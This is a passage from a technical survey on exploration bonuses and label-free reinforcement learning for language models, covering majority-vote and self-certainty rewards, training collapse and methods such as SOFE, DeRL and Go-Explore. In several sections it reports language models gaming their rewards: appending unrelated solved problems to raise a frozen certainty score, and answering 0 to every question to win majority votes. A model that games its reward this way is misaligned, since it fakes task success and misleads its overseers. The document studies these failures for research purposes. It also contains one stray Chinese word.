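| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model completely worked best, so using its scores made results worse. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a correct response in the right format from 976th to first.

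Accuracy at $N=512$ was at most 74.9% when the predictor learned to match a random network, as in random network distillation (RND), compared with 81.0% when it learned to match the reward model's own features. Predictors that matched those features more closely also did worse. Those with roughly half the error ended at 78.4% and 80.2%, while the simpler ones ended between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, which makes them look familiar. RND's bonus disappeared too early in Montezuma's Revenge for much the same reason.

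The predictor was trained once and the language model never changed, so these experiments don't test the penalty inside a training loop. A fixed predictor would keep the policy near the original responses, even when better ones are further away. If the predictor kept training on the policy's new responses, the penalty would shrink wherever the policy went, even if the reward model had no labels there. To avoid both problems, the designer could retrain the predictor only on responses that have also received outside labels, so that the penalty shrinks only where the reward model has labels to learn from.

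## Rewarding a language model for its own confidence or majority answer

Some methods train a language model on rewards derived from its own outputs, without outside labels or a separate reward model. The reward depends on either how often the model's answers agree or how strongly it favours particular next tokens. Because the policy is also the auxiliary model, every policy update changes the reward.

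Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use agreement. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions it has to answer, without the answer key:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. The software extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
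4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses, and the updated model casts the next vote.

### What a vote amplifies

Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which the model gives with probability 0.6, and it gives the right answer with probability 0.4. In a vote of five independent samples, the wrong answer wins if it appears at least three times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the binomial formula for a correct majority, which works just as well for a wrong one:

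$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

The wrong answer therefore earns the reward in 68% of votes. If the probabilities are exchanged, the right answer does.

| Probability of an answer in one sample | Chance that it wins a vote of five |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 94% |

An answer that the model gives more than half the time wins the majority vote even more often, while one it gives less than half the time wins less often than the model gives it. Training on the vote therefore tends to push an answer's probability away from one half, and each push upward makes the answer more likely to win the next vote. This stops when all the samples agree, because equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal. The model then keeps that answer unless training on other questions changes it.

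Taking more samples doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. With 64 samples, the wrong answer in the example wins the vote more than 90% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote into chance variation, which more samples reduce, and the bias of the model's true majority, which generally cannot be identified without outside labels.

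The right answer needs a probability above one half to win the majority vote only when there are two possible answers. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast the amplification could go. Suppose each round trains the policy to its optimum on a fixed vote, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its previous version. Each round then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer with probability 0.6 rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. Real updates don't reach the optimum. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability still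 converges to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

This amplification can raise a model's score without teaching it any new answers. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 on 60 questions and 0.4 on another 40, for an average accuracy of 52%. If training raises the first probability to 1 and lowers the second to 0, accuracy rises to 60%, the same score a majority vote over many samples would have reached before training. If the group sizes were swapped, accuracy would fall from 48% to 40%.

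### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier ones, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
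| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so it had not merely memorised its own votes.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of those in the middle of the difficulty range, so weak mathematics is unlikely to have been what held it back on the easiest ones. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71.2%.

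*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) applied nearly the same method to ordinary training sets and tested the trained models on other problems. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two of the three training sets, it matched training with the true answers.

### Rewarding certainty

Voting requires short final answers that software can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this with Intuitor, which rewards a model's self-certainty. This is the average distance between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's distribution $p_i$ over the next token:

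$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. Training works as follows:

1. The model writes seven responses to each problem.
2. The software computes the self-certainty of each response.
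3. GRPO makes the responses with above-average scores more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench tests writing code, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting what code will output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
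| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than the other rewards on mathematics and better on code, which the model had not trained on. But the LiveCodeBench result depended on the penalty in step 3. Without it, the model scored 8.1, lower than before training.

Intuitor also raised the GSM8K score of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% in a short run. Before training, that model mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Because the reward contains no arithmetic, the model is unlikely to have learned school arithmetic from it. Training probably helped it use the ability it already had.

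Other measures of certainty are easier to exploit. Rewarding the probability of the whole response teaches the model to write very little. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy instead encourages long, repetitive responses. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 100 predictable repetitions with an entropy near zero, the average drops to about 0.25. He and colleagues observed both failures. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an entropy reward, it ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt.

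### How wrong labels can still help

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote gave the right label 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's wrong answers being scattered. If the true answer is 7 and the vote picks 3, a response of 5 still correctly earns 0.

The 92% overstates how well the reward works, because the errors fall on the responses that matter most. In this example, every response of 7 earns 0 and every response of 3 earns 1, so the reward for this question still favours the wrong answer.

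*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. All questions update the same parameters, and in a large batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question itself. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether their errors add up. If 25 wrong labels each push the parameters one unit, the total push is about 5 units when the directions are unrelated and 25 units when they are the same.

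To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from several rewards with the update from true labels, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A similarity of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The estimates are corrected for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
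| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | not applicable | 0.90 |

Random errors cancelled out, but errors that followed a shared rule changed the direction of training. Self-certainty did worse than voting because it rewards the same kind of response on every question. Majority voting should fail in the same way when a misconception is widely shared.

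Cancellation cannot be the full explanation, because He and colleagues saw a similar benefit without it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected its answers, so the model was probably already close to solving them. Making it more decisive in general may have been enough to correct them.

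### Later collapse

On DAPO, the largest and hardest of Shafayat and colleagues' training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving with training on true answers. The majority reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, because its samples then always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both responses earned the full reward.

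The theorem by He and colleagues does not predict such a collapse, because it assumes that each question's majority answer stays the same. Under that assumption, accuracy would end at the level of the initial vote, not near zero, so the majority answers must have changed. Shared parameters probably made this possible, since they allow training on some questions to correct the answers to others but also to spread one convenient answer to all of them.

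He and colleagues tuned the settings for five rewards, including majority voting and self-certainty, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to see whether better settings could prevent the decline. Nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse. The model declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, but even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

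### A frozen scorer or one that changes

Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with either the current policy or a frozen copy of the original model. With the frozen copy, the policy learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by appending an unrelated problem that it had already solved. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy computed the score.

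Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse when the reward came from majority votes. Training with fixed labels from the original model's votes stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with updated labels did before it collapsed. The results probably differ because a frozen confidence scorer is easier to exploit than fixed labels. The scorer rates any text, so the policy can search for text that the scorer overrates, as with a reward model trained only once. With fixed labels, only one answer per question earns a reward, so answering 0 in every sample earns nothing unless 0 was the original majority answer.

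The changing scorer may also have stayed stable because the runs were short. Zhao and colleagues' main runs on this model lasted 58 updates, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 steps in He and colleagues' longest test. Frozen labels also have a drawback, since Wilson and colleagues found that they were nearly as accurate as the current policy's votes but produced an update much less like the one from true labels.

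### What predicts and delays collapse

The best predictor is how well the model's initial preferences match the right answers. He and colleagues measure this by the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards are correct. They tested seven models, choosing settings that speed up collapse. Three models failed within 22 steps, while the other four lasted between 112 and 195. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and that training used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test.

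He and colleagues say the test needs no labels, but checking whether a reward is correct requires the true answer. A designer without true answers could instead watch for the model giving the same final answer to unrelated questions.

The number of training questions also affects whether training collapses. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The对比 between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds each. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon gives consistent answers to each question in a small set, after which the reward stops changing it. In a large set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its answers differ, and it can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every question.

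Label-free training is therefore safer for adapting to a small test set than for long training on a large one. Even training on just 32 problems, chosen because the model's initial majority answer was usually wrong, improved results on other benchmarks without causing a collapse.

Several other measures help:

- Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. Choosing the questions with the strongest initial majority worked without any labels.
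- They also found that true answers to 1% of the questions were enough to show when to stop.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) combines votes on the original question with votes on a rephrased version. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models for which ordinary voting declined sharply.
- *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses at several levels of certainty, and reports better results than earlier certainty rewards.
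- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks responses with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

A model can also check its own work when checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then judged whether it was correct, and this judgement was the reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Judging an essay or a long proof is much harder than checking a sum, so the result may not carry over to those tasks.

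### Existing knowledge and new knowledge

Comparing the accuracy of single answers and majority votes helps to show what a model has gained from training. If training only makes each answer agree with the vote, the model is making better use of knowledge it already had. Single-answer accuracy then rises toward the accuracy of the original vote, while the vote stays the same.

Most of the gain in Wilson and colleagues' experiment was of this kind. Twenty steps of majority-vote training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, but raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with true labels raised single-answer accuracy by a similar 26.2 points, but raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5%. So the true labels helped most where the model's majority answer was wrong.

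Training on the majority answer corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard problems that the model had not trained on and had originally voted wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Zuo and colleagues found a larger effect on AMC, another competition set, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original 16-sample vote.

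Such results rule out the simplest account, in which training only moves the model's answers to each question toward the initial majority answer. They do not show that the model learned new mathematics, because its vote can also improve when it finishes more of its responses or applies a method it already uses on one problem to another. Wilson and colleagues tested a model on the hardest MATH-500 problems after ten steps of majority-vote training. Its 64 attempts included at least one right answer for about 86% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 54%. The model could therefore still improve its vote substantially by choosing better among answers it could already produce.

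To show that training adds new knowledge, researchers would need problems that the original model fails in thousands of attempts but the trained model solves. The closest look at single problems by He and colleagues suggests that training mostly reinforces existing answers instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the answer that was already most likely even more likely. A count bonus such as MERCI's favours rare lines of reasoning, whereas a reward for agreement or certainty makes them rarer.

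## Training a policy on a reward that keeps changing

A bonus that fades with visits is a non-stationary reward, so it has changed by the time the policy acts on what it has learned. Suppose room B lies at the end of a long hallway and the first visit earns a count bonus of 1.00. If the agent needs 50 more visits to learn to walk there reliably, the bonus will have fallen to 0.14 by then, but the agent's value estimates will still partly reflect the earlier, larger bonuses. A self-reinforcing reward causes less trouble because it grows in the places the policy already visits.

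A designer can deal with the changing reward by adjusting the auxiliary model's training data, what the policy observes, how the agent returns to places it has found, or how the bonus combines with the task reward.

### Fitting the model to all past data

State marginal matching starts from a target distribution $p^*(s)$, which sets how often the agent should visit each state. The target is usually uniform, but a designer can also give dangerous states a low probability. The reward is

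$$r(s) = \ln p^*(s) - \ln q(s)$$

where $q$ is a density model's estimate of how often the agent visits $s$. The reward is positive for states the agent visits too rarely and negative for states it visits too often. In the two-player game from *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, one side's gain is the other's loss. The density model does well by predicting where the agent goes, and the policy does well by going where the model gives a low probability.

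In the two-room example, the agent's behavior depends on which steps are used to train the density model. The agent has spent 99 steps in A and one in B, the target is an even split, and each new policy spends ten steps in whichever room gives more reward. The density model adds one to each count. If it trains only on the latest policy's steps, the agent keeps alternating between the rooms, as described earlier. If it trains on all the steps so far, the agent stays in B for ten rounds, until the counts are 99 in A and 101 in B, and then starts to alternate.

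| Density model trained on | Steps in A after 20 rounds | Steps in B | Reward in the better room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 199 | 101 | 1.79 |
| All past data | 149 | 151 | 0.01 |

When the model is trained on all past data, an old imbalance still affects the reward, so the agent corrects it. The version trained only on the latest policy's data also fails to reach an uneven target. If the designer wants the agent to spend 75% of its time in A, the agent still alternates and averages 50% in the long run, whereas with all past data it approaches 75%. A predictor that forgets old states, as RND's can, behaves more like the latest-policy version.

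### Why the last policy explores badly

In both versions, each single policy spends all its time in one room. When the density model is fixed, the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in a given state. Training can therefore end on a policy that never enters half the world. The collection of past policies does explore well, because the agent draws one at random at the start of each episode.

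An agent that picks one of several policies at random has to keep that policy for the whole episode. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor with 20 cells on each side, and has one policy that walks left and one that walks right. If it picks a policy once per episode, it reaches one end in 20 steps. If it flips a coin between the two policies at every step, it typically ends up only four or five cells from the start in that time.

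Replying to the other side's whole history is called fictitious play and dates from 1951. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each reply to the other's last move can cycle forever. If each replies to the average of the other's past moves, the averages converge to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. For exploration, the average of the past policies then matches the target as closely as any policy can. The guarantee assumes that both sides find their best reply in every round and that the density model can represent every policy's visits exactly. Neural networks don't fully satisfy either condition. The robot experiments also simplified the procedure by using only the latest density model, although that model does train on all past data.

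Averaging still made a clear difference in practice. Without it, the policy and the density model alternated between the left and right halves of a small grid world where every model could be computed exactly. On a simulated robot arm looking for unknown goals, state marginal matching with averaging needed a quarter as many episodes as ICM to reach the same performance. Without averaging, it did about as well as ICM, so the choice between a density model and a prediction error seems to matter less than whether the old policies are averaged. ICM and RND have the same two-player structure, so a designer using either one can also save policies throughout training and sample from them.

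The same game also explains a weakness of skill discovery. With several skills, the reward for skill $z$ becomes

$$r_z(s) = \ln p^*(s) - \ln \rho_z(s) + \ln p(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $\rho_z(s)$ is how often that skill visits $s$. The last two terms are DIAYN's reward. DIAYN lacks the term $-\ln\rho_z(s)$, which rewards a skill for entering states it has rarely visited.

### A guarantee that allows for errors

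Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, reach a similar guarantee without assuming perfect replies. They look for the mixture of policies whose visits have the highest entropy, $H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Each round has four steps:

1. The software estimates $d$ for the current mixture.
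2. It sets the reward for each state to the slope of the entropy there, which is approximately $-\ln d(s) - 1$.
3. A new policy trains on this reward.
4. The software adds the new policy to the mixture with weight $\eta$ and multiplies the older weights by $1-\eta$.

The reward stays fixed while a policy trains on it, so the usual convergence proofs apply within each round. In the two-room example with $\eta = 0.1$, B's share of the time rises from 1% to 11% and then 20%. It passes one half in the seventh round and then stays between 47% and 53%. A smaller $\eta$ would keep the share closer to one half but take more rounds to get there.

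Hazan and colleagues prove that the final mixture comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible entropy, even if the density estimates and the trained policies have small errors. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

$$T = \frac{40|S|}{0.1\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{\ln|S|}{0.1\,\varepsilon}$$

With 100 states, for which the highest possible entropy is 4.6, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this comes to about 720,000 rounds, each of which trains a new policy. The number is so high largely because the slope of the entropy is infinite at states the mixture never visits, so the proof has to smooth the entropy. Smoother objectives need far fewer rounds.

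They also use an older result that makes the mixture easier to deploy. If a single policy chooses actions in each state in the same proportions as the mixture, it visits every state as often as the mixture does. In the corridor, this policy flips a coin in the starting cell to pick a direction, then keeps going that way. A designer could therefore train one network to imitate the mixture's recorded actions.

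The experiments were small. A simulated four-legged robot reached more distinct positions as the number of policies in the mixture grew, but the only comparison was with random actions.

### Showing the policy the counts

A policy that does not observe the visit counts cannot tell which room gives more reward. SOFE, a method from Creus Castanyer and colleagues, solves this by adding the changing quantity $\phi_t$ to the policy's input, which makes the reward a fixed function of what the policy observes. The policy can then learn to head for the room with the lower count, and this rule stays correct as the counts change.

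This requires the next $\phi$ to depend only on the current $\phi$ and the latest transition. Counts satisfy the condition, since each visit adds 1 to one entry. The mean and variance of a Gaussian density model and the matrix $C$ of the elliptical bonus also satisfy it. But the embedding used in the elliptical bonus also changes as it trains, so giving the policy $C$ as input only partly solves the problem. For RND, the policy would need all the predictor's weights as input, which is far too many.

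In three mazes of 32 by 32 cells, agents generally covered more of the map when they observed the counts than when they only received the bonus. In a version with a goal that took 75 correct actions to reach, PPO, A2C (another standard algorithm) and PPO with a memory came close to the best possible score only with SOFE, even though the network with a memory could in principle have learned to count visits itself. SOFE also helped the elliptical bonus in Procgen-Maze, where the agent observes images of a new maze in each episode. The agent reached the goal consistently only when it also observed $C$.

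Part of this gain may come from the information in the table of counts, which shows the agent where it has not been, rather than from a stable reward. When the researchers gave trained agents a false table in which every cell but one had been visited, the agents went straight to the unvisited cell. Another concern is that counts covering all of training keep growing, so the network has to handle larger inputs than any it has trained on.

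### Training two policies

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeRL, a method that trains separate policies for exploration and exploitation. The exploration policy collects all the data and trains on both the task reward and the changing intrinsic reward. The exploitation policy, which performs the task, trains on the same data with only the task reward, which is fixed.

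The exploitation policy therefore learns from actions the exploration policy chose. The actor-critic versions correct for this by weighting each action by its probability under the exploitation policy divided by its probability under the exploration policy. An action that the exploitation policy would take 90% of the time and the exploration policy 1% of the time gets a weight of 90, and a few such samples can dominate an update. Some drops in performance during training coincided with unstable weights. A penalty for differences between the two policies reduced the variation.

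Both methods have results on DeepSea, an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, moves down one row per step, and reaches the goal in the bottom right only if it goes right at every step. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, so without exploration an agent learns to go left. With $N=30$, random actions succeed about once in a billion episodes. The best possible score is 0.99.

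| Algorithm and method | $N=10$ | $N=14$ | $N=20$ | $N=24$ | $N=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, DeRL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| DQN, SOFE | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| A2C, count bonus only | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| A2C, DeRL | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A2C, SOFE | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PPO, count bonus only | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
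| PPO, DeRL | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| PPO, SOFE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

At the largest size, SOFE clearly beats DeRL only with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values from a replay buffer, but its standard deviation there is 0.33. SOFE scores slightly lower than DeRL with A2C and slightly higher with PPO, but all four scores are close to zero. Plain PPO with a count bonus scores 0.20, more than PPO with SOFE or DeRL. At $N=20$, plain A2C has the highest score of all.

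The DQN comparison is also uneven. DeRL uses DQN only for the exploitation policy, while A2C collects the data. The DeRL scores in the SOFE comparison also match those Schäfer and colleagues published two years earlier. Differences in implementation could therefore explain part of the gap.

The stronger argument for DeRL is that its performance depends less on the weight of the bonus. Schäfer and colleagues varied this weight from 0.01 to 100. On the smallest DeepSea grid, the A2C and DQN versions of DeRL came close to the best score at almost every weight, while the agents with a single policy were more sensitive, especially to large weights. The advantage was smaller in Hallway, a corridor where the bonus works against the task because the agent has to stop at a goal even if there are unexplored cells beyond it. All the methods failed there when the weight was very small or very large.

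### Returning before exploring

A bonus can make a distant frontier valuable without giving the agent a reliable way back to it. One cause is detachment, as in the earlier two-corridor example, where the agent uses up the bonus along a route and then forgets the route. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) consider two fixes in *Go-Explore*. A replay buffer could preserve the route, but it would have to be large enough to keep the data until the agent needs them, and large buffers can make training unstable. Slowly restoring old bonuses would draw the agent back, but the agent could then abandon the same frontier repeatedly.

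The other cause is derailment. Agents usually take some random actions to discover new states, and these can prevent an agent from returning to a state it has already found. If a route takes 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes the route on only 0.6% of attempts. Reducing the randomness makes the agent more likely to reach the state, but it then explores less once it gets there.

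Go-Explore separates the journey from the exploration:

1. The software groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive with the best known route to each cell.
2. It picks a cell at random, favouring promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
3. It returns the agent to that cell without random actions, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. The agent explores from there, in Atari games with 100 random actions.
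5. The software adds any new cells and better routes to the archive.

The software uses novelty to choose a cell, not to compute a reward, so no policy has to learn from a changing reward. Every cell keeps some chance of being chosen, so the agent cannot permanently lose a frontier. The search produces action sequences that may fail after the slightest disturbance, so a second phase trains a policy on the best of them while the game randomly repeats some actions.

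*First return, then explore* reported in 2020 that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best earlier result under the same rules was 11,618. In Pitfall, where no earlier agent had scored any points under those rules, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average. When the designers defined the cells by the player's room, position and keys instead of by shrunken images, the scores rose to 1.7 million in Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 in Pitfall.

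Restoring the simulator is a large advantage, but many real tasks do not allow it. Another version instead trains a policy to return by following the stored route cell by cell. With the hand-designed cells, it scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. When the policy was also used to explore, it found more than four times as many new cells as random actions did, because the agent has to learn only once how to get past each kind of obstacle.

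The most direct comparison between Go-Explore and a novelty bonus used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent with a count bonus on the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. The researchers attribute the failure to derailment, but Go-Explore could also restore the simulator to saved states, which the other agent could not do.

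Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *When to Go, and When to Explore*, isolate one part of the method by running the same algorithm with and without exploration after the agent reaches its goal. This extra exploration improved results in MiniGrid more than tuning the ordinary exploration settings did. Letting the agent adapt when and for how long to explore after reaching a goal improved results further.

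### Separating the bonus from the task's value

Most agents still add a bonus to the task reward, so a single value estimate combines the two. Suppose a bonus of 1 disappears, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new target. The old bonus's contribution to the estimate then takes 22 updates to fall to about 0.1. Since these updates usually happen when the agent visits the state, the agent may have to keep returning there before its estimate reflects the loss of the bonus.

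Morere and Ramos learn two values instead, $Q$ from the task reward and $U$ from the bonus, and combine them only when choosing an action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a)\,\big]$$

If both estimates were exact, their sum would equal a single value for the combined reward. Keeping the estimates separate lets the designer change $\kappa$ at any time without retraining, and setting it to 0 gives a policy for the task alone.

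In a small taxi task, exploration stopped once an agent had done well in five test episodes in a row. Agents that learned separate values for the task reward and the bonus reached this point after 111 episodes on average, compared with 242 for agents that learned from the sum of the two. Afterwards, the agents with separate values kept an average return of 0.08, while those with a summed reward dropped to −33.26 because old bonuses were still part of the values that guided them. In another small task, multiplying the task reward by 100 made the agents with a summed reward perform worse, even though the weight of the bonus rose in proportion, while the agents with separate values did as well as before. The agents in both tasks stored their values in tables, so these results do not show how large the benefit is with neural networks, although RND's best agent in Montezuma's Revenge also used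 separate value estimates.

Separate values do not update old bonuses in a replay buffer. Morere and Ramos therefore recompute the stored bonuses after every episode, as PEBBLE does with its reward model's scores. This requires one more pass through the buffer, but in their method it also speeds up learning. DeRL avoids the issue for its exploitation policy by storing only task rewards.

### Scaling and fading the bonus

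A weight that works in one task can fail in another, because both the bonus and the task reward vary in size. Designers often correct for this by dividing the bonus by its recent spread, as RND does. Like MERCI's standardising, this can stop the bonus from fading, so the designer also needs to reduce the bonus's weight over time.

Morere and Ramos tested the schedule $\kappa(t) = 1/(1+ct)$. With a very large $c$, which ends exploration almost immediately, agents quickly found a fairly good policy. With $c = 0.1$, they did worse at first but later found a better one. Schäfer and colleagues varied how fast the bonus itself faded, for instance by changing the amount each visit added to the count, from 0.01 to 100. A bonus that faded too slowly disrupted training, and one that faded too fast had little effect on exploration.

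### Capping the bonus for language models

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, combine a weight that falls over time with a cap. Their method trains language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They first tried counting hash codes of whole responses, but most responses fell into the same or neighbouring codes. They then turned to the model's own surprise at its response:

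$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the response. This bonus is nearly the opposite of Intuitor's reward for certainty. The loop is self-correcting, because training on a response makes it more likely and so less surprising, which lowers its bonus. But the policy is also the auxiliary model, so the bonus doesn't include a separate model's error. On average it measures little more than how random the policy's writing is, so it is important to limit the bonus.

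The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the answer, $\omega_t$ is the weight at step $t$, $\alpha$ sets the scale of the bonus and $\kappa$ is now the strength of the cap. With $\omega_t = \alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$, a correct response with $r = 1$ and $B = 0.3$ earns 1.3, and a very surprising one earns at most 1.5. A wrong response with $r = -1$ can rise only to −0.5, so surprise never turns a penalty into a reward. Among wrong answers, the confident ones receive the largest penalty.

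GRPO can partly undo the cap, because it scores each response against the others in its group. If a group contains two responses, both wrong, with total rewards of −0.9 and −0.5, standardising turns these into −1 and +1. Training then makes the more surprising wrong answer more likely. This encourages exploration on problems the model cannot solve, but the new answers may be no better. MERCI applies its cap after standardising, which prevents this but leaves no bonus when every response is wrong.

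Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several schedules for $\omega_t$. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 |
| Weight falling in a straight line | 48.7 |
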